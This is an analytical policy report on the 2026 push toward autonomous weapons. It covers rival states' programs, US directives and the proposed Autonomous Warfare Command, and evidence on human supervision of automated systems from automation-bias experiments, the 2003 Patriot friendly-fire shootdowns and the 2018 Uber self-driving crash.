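Governments also adopt autonomy because they expect their rivals to. In January, the Department of War (2026) opened its AI strategy with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the United States has declined to support an international resolution on autonomous weapons, citing the need to keep its lead over China and Russia. In 2019, France's armed forces ministry argued that failing to adopt AI would mean missing a major technological turning point, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

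Fear of rivals' autonomous weapons goes beyond the public evidence. China's official position, in its 2019 defence white paper, is that "intelligent" warfare is on the horizon, which leaves open who or what will choose the targets. Grantland and colleagues cite more specific press reports that military engineers are training software to coordinate swarms of drones and four-legged "robot wolves", and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco has shown a combat vehicle that runs on the Chinese language model DeepSeek. China has not used these systems in combat. Grantland and colleagues also cite a 2020 Brookings judgement that outsiders can't assess with high confidence how mature such weapons are, or whether Chinese forces have them. Demonstrations and laboratory work since then haven't done much to settle the question.

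Russia's defence minister has officially claimed automatic target capture for its drones, but three Russian programs that Grantland and colleagues describe only inform people or make calculations for them. Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates firing data, and ZOV Maps shows units where they are. Since 2025, Russia has also been collecting video, flight data and strike results on a large scale, which engineers could use to train software that does more by itself.

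Ukraine made its drone forces a separate military branch in 2024, but its official policy still leaves the final decision on a target to a person. A former defence minister has launched an "Army of Robots" initiative, according to a headline alongside the C4ISRNET article *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). This is a press report about someone who has left office, so it isn't evidence that Ukrainian policy has changed.

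Britain's policy could permit weapons that attack without live supervision. The Ministry of Defence has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, and its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. But people can meet this requirement by setting suitable limits in advance on where and what the weapon attacks. The government's 2025 defence review put more emphasis on a "digital targeting web" linking sensors to weapons, which could work with a person approving every strike.

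### How the pressures became American policy

In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Joint Staff cites speed and rivals as reasons for the shift toward human monitoring. It writes that together they "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It expects AI to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. The Joint Staff also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the document does not provide them. The Joint Staff says the revision took several years, so the shift may have begun before the Trump administration.

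The official who denied that the Pentagon's AI selects or strikes targets by itself was describing present systems, while the Joint Staff was describing future ones, so the denial is consistent with the doctrine. The denial is also not a commitment to keep the present arrangement. The official added that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That phrase is loose enough that the Pentagon could require a person to approve the start of an operation, let software initiate each attack within it, and still say that a human was in the loop for the critical decision.

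The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gave them 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also ordered a plan for more computing power, a training curriculum and standard methods for testing AI. One reason the president gave was that competitors were deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

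The memorandum requires a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, but it doesn't order any force to make a particular weapon more autonomous. Many of its orders concern commercial models, which mostly analyse data and give advice. Its definition of controllability may matter more for weapons. The White House defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon would meet this definition if a supervisor could watch it and stop it, even if the supervisor didn't approve any of its shots.

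Critics and sympathetic readers agree that the memorandum puts speed first. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum keeps earlier language about human accountability but drops the layers of review that the Biden administration required before deployment. The privacy group EPIC calls the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

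### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's plans for a drone headquarters grew quickly in 2026. Inside Government Contracts reports that Hegseth told Congress on April 29 to expect a "sub-unified" command, which would sit under an existing one. On September 30, he announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of October 1, 2027. He also created Project Agincourt to prepare for it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

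Hegseth mainly argued that the Pentagon buys equipment too slowly. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Project Agincourt is meant to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to test and change systems quickly. The Pentagon will also create career paths for "autonomous warfighters", so it evidently expects autonomous systems to need many trained people.

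The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission requires. In a November 30 memo, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, describe the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and winning "the cost exchange". A fleet of cheap, remotely piloted drones could do both. Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, told DefenseScoop that its own autonomous warfare command will use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms". The Army's plans are more specific. On October 1, its acting secretary ordered faster work to field autonomous fires (such as artillery and missiles), combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review.

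The November memo, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, sets these deadlines:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to set up robotics careers |
| December 31, 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a military service |
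| January 7, 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

It isn't clear how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. But the National Law Review says the president can create one under existing powers, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, and that legislation may be needed only for special budget and buying powers. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander. West and Strasiser write that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

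The Senate Armed Services Committee supports a similar idea. Section 917 of its annual defence bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget, but the House version has no matching provision. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts about the new command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

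Money may be a bigger obstacle than the law. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the new command's start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Nearly all of the roughly $54 billion that the Pentagon requested for its existing autonomous warfare group is supposed to come from the same bill, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). But Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion defence version of that bill "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He thought a version with about $100 billion for defence had better prospects, and supported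 moving some items to the regular budget. Democrats won both houses in November, as Defense Daily reported, so Republicans have until early January to pass a bill on their own.

Several critics object to the command rather than to autonomous weapons. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project* reports that Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, told Defense One that combatant commands normally run operations and that an agency for developing drones would make more sense. He thought it would be "a very bad idea" for a distant headquarters to take over drone operations from the services. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that the Senate's version of the command would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". If he is right, the command would itself push the services toward autonomy, because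 its budget and influence would depend on their using more of these systems.

### Whether competition makes autonomy unavoidable

The argument that competition will force autonomy on everyone has three premises: autonomous weapons beat weapons that wait for human approval, rivals will build them, and nobody can verify a promise not to. The last premise is fairly strong, since an autonomous attack can look exactly like a remotely piloted one. The first is weaker because whether autonomous weapons have the advantage depends on the task.

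Suppose a force sends 100 drones against enemy vehicles, and 40 lose their links before anyone can approve a target. If the force requires approval, only 60 drones attack. Assume they all hit enemy vehicles. If the force doesn't require approval, all 100 attack, and the software picks 90 enemy vehicles and 10 wrong ones. Autonomy adds 30 correct hits and 10 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong hit does less harm than three correct hits do good. A commander might accept this if the wrong vehicles are decoys or wrecks, but not if they are ambulances or the force's own tanks.

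A rival's use of autonomy doesn't by itself make autonomous attacks worthwhile for an army, but a rival can change the numbers in this calculation. If better jammers cut 80 links instead of 40, autonomy adds 70 correct hits for the same 10 wrong ones. A large enough drone attack can also leave a defender too little time to approve each interception. Competition therefore creates the strongest pressure for autonomy in defence against fast or massed attacks, where armies have accepted automatic fire for decades.

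Rivals have also agreed on limits. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only nuclear weapons, although Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement on autonomous weapons in general. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted to hand that decision to software. Giving up antipersonnel mines is harder, because they are cheap and militarily useful. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning them, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Five countries that border Russia have recently left, citing the Russian threat. Countries can therefore accept limits without the largest powers, but may abandon them when they expect a war.

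Governments show little sign of reaching a general agreement on military AI. Grantland and colleagues report that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit signed its declaration, and that the United States and China both declined. That makes further adoption likely, although governments could still choose to accept limits.

### What slows the change

The main technical obstacle is recognizing targets, and the harm from an error depends on where the weapon searches. Nearly every vehicle close to the front may be military, while most vehicles on a road far behind it may be civilian. If 100 civilian cars pass in an hour, software that wrongly attacks one in every 100 it examines will attack about one an hour. Machine-learning software may also get worse at recognizing targets when the enemy changes its camouflage, so a good test result from spring may not hold in autumn.

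Friendly fire is a particular problem in Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and capture each other's vehicles. A camera image may show that a vehicle is a tank without showing whose it is. A drone that has lost its link also can't receive a warning that a friendly column has moved onto the road, as a pilot with a working radio could. Friendly vehicles could broadcast an identifying signal, but the enemy might use it to find them.

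Commanders also have reason to distrust a weapon whose mistakes they must answer for, though there is little direct evidence that they do. A Ukrainian developer claims that both sides can use full autonomy but rarely do. This may reflect distrust, or terminal guidance may be good enough for most attacks. West and Strasiser seem to expect doubts. In an October 19 letter, they promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that exercises, competitions and combat will determine which ones the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk. These tests could restrain autonomy or encourage it, depending on how they are scored. Counting only hits and cost would reward software that attacks without waiting, but also counting wrong targets might not.

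In many military tasks, advice from AI already brings most of the benefit. Several projects in the Pentagon's January strategy involve such tasks. According to Breaking Defense, one supports battle management, another builds simulations, and a third links intelligence to weapons development. The Joint Staff's doctrine also mentions using AI to compare data from several sources and verify it, which might have helped in Minab.

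Suppose staff take four hours to prepare a target, a commander takes 10 minutes to approve it, and a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, for a total of 270 minutes. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, the total falls to 35. Removing the approval would save only another 10 minutes and give up the last chance to stop a mistake. But approval's share of the total has risen from 4 percent to 29 percent, which makes the commander look more like the bottleneck. Software that only advises can therefore add to the pressure to let software act without approval.

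## How well human supervision works

A commander's ten-minute approval is worth keeping only if the commander would sometimes refuse a wrong strike. To prevent an error, a supervisor needs time, independent information, an understanding of when the machine tends to fail, and a control that works. Supervision can fail if any of these is missing. An air defence crew may have good displays but only seconds to read them. The officers who set the coordinates for the Minab strike relied on outdated information. A safety driver who doesn't know that a car's software can't anticipate jaywalkers has less reason to watch for them. A stop button can't stop a drone whose radio link is jammed.

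### How long a review takes

The time needed for human review is the easiest requirement to calculate. If an army's software proposes 1,000 targets a day, the number of reviewers the army needs on duty at all times is 1,000 times the length of a review in hours, divided by 24.

| Time per target | Total per day | Reviewers on duty round the clock | Eight-hour shifts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Fewer than 1 | 1 |
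| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 | 250 |

One person can review a list of 1,000 targets in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but spending half an hour on each would take 63 people working an eight-hour day. That is about three times the 20 people who ran targeting in Maven's best-known demonstration, and about 3% of the 2,000 it had taken in 2003. An army that saves most of its targeting staff by using software could use a small part of the saving to employ reviewers. Before the war with Iran, the United States instead cut Central Command's civilian-harm team to one person. If that person had reviewed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had 29 seconds for each.

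Reviewers could also save time by spending 20 seconds on each of 900 routine targets and half an hour on each of 100 doubtful ones, which takes 55 hours, or seven shifts. But this works only if they can identify the doubtful targets from a quick look, and the school in Minab might well have passed as routine because the database listed it as a military site.

An Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target identified by the AI system Lavender. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing the Washington Post, they say Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

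### Experiments on automation bias

More time helps only if people use it to question the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, although the Chinese and Russian samples included only city residents.

Participants used features such as an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

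People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show better judgement. A more informative result is that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were correct rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased.

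The participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to follow advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time and the survey group 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description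 made almost no difference to the survey group.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the comparison group, and five rounds give only a rough measure of skill to use in adjusting for that gap. The cadets also took the test three years after the comparison group, when more people had used AI. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the cadets were students rather than experienced officers. The experiment measured only whether people followed bad advice, so it can't show whether they would notice something the machine had missed.

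Automation bias may be stronger when a system is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who checks 100 recommendations a day will see about ten errors a day if the software is wrong 10 percent of the time. If it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the reviewer will see about one error every ten days and get little practice at spotting them. Supervisors could add known errors to the queue to keep reviewers in practice and measure how many errors they catch.

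### Trusting the machine too little

People can also reject correct advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

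The West Point study reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials with AI advice and 45.1 percent of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so the figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The wrong-advice figures may be too low, since a participant whose first answer was wrong had no reason to switch. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that cadets were harder to mislead than the public, but little evidence of how often either group ignored good advice.

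### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot did well at its main job in the war, destroying ballistic missiles. According to a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, at least eight of them successfully. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

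On March 23, a battery's software classified the approaching Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without its crew noticing, according to FlightGlobal (2004). A simpler, unencrypted code could still have identified the aircraft, but Energy Daily reports that the battery had not loaded what it needed to read that code. The software also used generic criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which nobody had adapted to a war in which Iraqi aircraft weren't flying and such an attack was unlikely.

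The operators accepted the classification and fired on the Tornado. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the crew as inexperienced and the decision as split-second. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the crew's training. "Autonomous" seems to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, rather than firing with no person involved, since FlightGlobal connects it to the communications equipment. People could have prevented the shot, but they had little time and no good independent source to check the classification against.

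The Defense Science Board says that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army trained crews to trust the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

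This training makes more sense against a heavy missile attack. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to seven minutes for two types of Iraqi missile. By their estimate, failing to fire could lead to thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot had to engage only nine missiles. If software correctly labelled all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 9 real alarms and 41 false ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about most of them, even though the software labelled 99.9 percent of the sorties correctly.

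The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also wanted the military to fix the identification system, share more data between radars and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would help even a poorly informed crew, because it would know in advance where not to shoot. The Army was reportedly already speeding up work on a new system for tracking friendly forces. In a report for the think tank CNAS (2017), the psychologist John Hawley, who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. That seems right, since either a working identification signal or a more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado.

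### The Uber crash

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

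| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle that isn't in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
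| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The sensors had detected her early enough, but the software discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. If the car had braked at the software's maximum as soon as it detected the emergency, about 22 metres from Herzberg, it would have slowed to about 18 mph by the time it reached her. This is the best case, in which the brakes reach full force at once.

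The operator was supposed to make up for these limits, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

The board also blamed how Uber had set up the supervision. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the board says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. It recorded its operators on video but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. That braking might have prevented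 the crash or made it less severe.

Uber changed the software and the supervision before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, could anticipate jaywalking and no longer delayed emergency braking. Volvo's braking system stayed on. Uber put a second employee back in the car and added a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber was assessing its own product, but its claim suggests that better software would have helped more than a faster alarm, because an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have left the operator almost no time to stop.

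### Approving, stopping and limiting in advance

A supervisor's inattention delays a machine that needs her approval to act, but lets it go ahead if she can only stop it. Suppose software proposes 100 wrong actions, and the supervisor watches 66 percent of the time, as the Uber operator did at best, and recognises 80 percent of the errors she sees. With only a stop button, she prevents about 53 errors (66 × 0.8). If the software has to wait for her approval, she eventually looks at all 100 and prevents 80.

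This advantage disappears if she approves actions without looking at them, which is tempting when most requests are harmless. Approval also delays all the correct actions. A third option is to set limits beforehand and let the machine act inside them:

| | Approving each action | Stopping an action | Setting limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the supervisor does nothing | The machine waits | The machine acts | The machine acts within the limits |
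| When a person must decide | Before each action | Before the harm is done | Hours or days earlier |
| Suitable example | A strike on a building | Data-centre cooling | Defence against incoming missiles |
| Typical failure | Routine approval | Inattention or a lost link | A situation nobody expected |

Human approval suits slow decisions with irreversible results. A stop button suits processes that go wrong gradually, such as a server room overheating, or actions that someone can undo. It works poorly for a missile that has seconds left to fly or a car about to hit a pedestrian. A commander could combine these methods by approving a drone's target, keeping the power to call off the attack and prohibiting the drone from leaving a certain area.

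### Supervision at machine speed

Critics of fast autonomous weapons can argue that human supervision of them is nominal. If the software acts within a second, the operator can't check the target, and often sees only what the same software has put on the screen. More training doesn't solve this, because even an attentive person needs time to recognise an error and respond. The Uber crash supports this argument for the final second, though an attentive operator could have acted earlier. The Patriot case also supports it, because the people responsible for judging threats had little information besides the system's own assessment.

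The best reply is that people can make the important decisions earlier, when they have time. They can restrict an autonomous weapon to an area, a period and a type of target. For example, suppose a drone's software wrongly attacks 1 percent of the civilian cars it sees, and that 100 such cars an hour use a road by day and five an hour at night:

- A three-hour search by day: 300 cars × 1% = 3 wrong attacks
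- A half-hour search at night: 2.5 cars × 1% = 0.025 wrong attacks

The time limits reduce the expected number of wrong attacks by a factor of 120, with the same software and nobody watching. Speed limits can have a similar effect on the road. When Uber resumed testing, it kept its cars below 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a car going 25 mph needs about 31 percent of the distance to brake that it needs at 45 mph.

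This reply is more convincing for a warship's missile defences than for weapons used where civilians and friendly forces are present, because the limits depend on what people knew when they set them. A road that was empty then may be full of refugees by the time the weapon reaches it. Shorter missions reduce this problem, but they also give the weapon less time to find a target.

People can also set bad limits. Before the crash, Uber had already restricted its cars to mapped routes and a maximum of 45 mph. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly saw people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software still couldn't predict such crossings. People had also chosen Patriot's classification criteria in advance, and those criteria were a poor fit for the war. A mistake in such criteria can affect every machine that uses them, whereas a distracted operator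 usually affects only one.

The limits also have to work when the machine's other systems fail. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to detect that it has left its permitted area. A separate timer that disarms the weapon after 30 minutes would still work, because it doesn't need a radio link or a correct position.

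## Rules, reviews and supplier limits

Engineers can fit a weapon with a timer that disarms it after 30 minutes, but somebody has to insist on it. The law of war applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones, but it has no specific rule about timers, radio links or how long a drone may search for a target. Four more specific safeguards exist or are under negotiation:

| Safeguard | What it binds | Who checks | How to waive or escape it |
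|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | American autonomous weapons, with exemptions | Senior Pentagon officials | The deputy secretary can waive the review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the rules |
| The Senate committee's draft law | American autonomous weapons and military AI | Pentagon testers, with reports to Congress | Congress has not passed it, and could later amend it |
| A UN instrument | Countries that join, if it is binding | Not settled | A country can stay out or withdraw |
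| A supplier's terms | One company's product | The supplier | The customer can refuse the terms or buy elsewhere |

### How Directive 3000.09 works

Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any class of weapon. The armed forces may develop and field an autonomous weapon if three senior officials approve it before formal development and again before it goes to troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

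The first review covers the design and the test plan. The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and must complete its attack within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. For the second review, officials need test results showing that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Lawyers must review the weapon at both stages. Software changes made after the final tests must be tested too, which could be a lot of work if engineers retrain a target-recognition model every few weeks.

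Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, although they still need ordinary testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode for choosing targets by themselves
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attack by firing at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
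- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The first exemption depends on what the weapon can do, not just on how a unit plans to use it. A drone that has a mode for picking its own targets needs the review even if the unit's orders require an operator to approve every target. The exemption allows terminal guidance, so an exempt drone that loses its radio link may finish attacking a truck its operator selected, but it must not look for another target.

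The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". As Just Security recounts, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but it makes violations hard to identify. One commander might approve an attack on a single truck seen on video, while another sends 20 drones to hunt trucks along 50 kilometres of road. Both have exercised some judgement, and the directive doesn't limit how many attacks one decision may cover or how old the information behind it may be.

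Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved, so it allows for operation without a human in the loop.

All the reviewers work for the Pentagon, and outsiders can't easily tell how strict they are. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon hasn't directly denied deploying one. Just Security says Project Whiplash, an effort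 to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28 speeds up the legal review for counter-drone weapons, which lawyers should complete within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov. The memo also requires officials to grant interim approvals when testing suggests low or manageable risk, and it bars the services from repeating each other's safety reviews unless a change to the system creates new risk.

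Under an updated version of the memo from November 5, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An official who refuses a request also has to sign an explanation, so the memo makes it easier to approve a doubtful weapon than to reject one. However, the memo doesn't single out autonomous weapons, and much of this equipment only detects or jams drones. There are also good reasons to act quickly when drones are flying over military bases.

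### The overdue update

In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, the president ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by September 3, with annual reviews after that. No new text appears to have become public by late November, so it isn't clear what has changed, if anything. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

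Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that allies might withdraw the bases and overflight rights American forces depend on if an American weapon killed their citizens. An enemy could therefore benefit from tricking a hastily tested weapon into attacking the wrong people. He asked for answers by June 26. NOTUS reported the week after he sent the letter that he had not heard back, and no reply seems to have become public since.

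Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the military will want reliable weapons whatever the directive requires. The military has a strong incentive to prevent friendly fire, because soldiers won't want to use a weapon that might hit them. It has less incentive to protect civilians in another country, who have no say in what the Pentagon buys. Horowitz still thinks Congress should put the central role of human decisions into law.

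### The Senate committee's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive.

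The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds concrete requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation. It must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It must also comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

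These requirements may be hard to apply to a drone that has lost its radio link, since nobody can supervise it or take manual control. A strict reading would rule out many long-range weapons that search for targets, which seems unlikely in a bill meant to increase autonomy. A looser reading might accept a timer as the means of termination, and supervision that lasts only until the link fails. The Pentagon would probably be the first to choose between these readings, when it wrote the detailed rules.

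Record-keeping would help investigators tell autonomous attacks from remotely piloted ones. A useful record would include the camera image, the software version, the score the software gave the target and whether the drone's link to its operator was working. Engineers could then run the same image through the same model again. But an attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, and it can send the record beforehand only if it has a link. Investigators are therefore most likely to lack records from drones that were out of contact and chose targets by themselves.

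The bill would also create an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose 20 units each use a weapon 50 times, and its software makes a particular error once in every 200 uses. The error would happen about five times in the 1,000 uses, but each unit would have a 78 percent chance of never seeing it. Most units that did see it would see it only once and might dismiss it as bad luck. The repository would make the pattern visible, as long as units report honestly.

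The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A test requirement is much less useful if the testers can't afford enough trials to find rare errors.

Congress has not passed the bill. The House approved its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate bill because of the war with Iran (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Staff began merging the two versions in September. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the four committee leaders planned to meet for the first time the following week, and that neither chamber was likely to vote before December. It still predicted that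 the bill would become law, but listed total spending and the war among the major disputes. The senior Democrat on the House committee is unsure whether the president would sign a compromise.

The AI rules have a better chance of becoming law than the bill's troubles suggest. They largely follow a bill by two leading Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them as part of its basic text. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again, but Democrats will control both chambers.

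### Limits on nuclear decisions

The committee's text would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. American policy already keeps a person in control of this decision, so the prohibition would mainly stop a later president from changing that policy without Congress.

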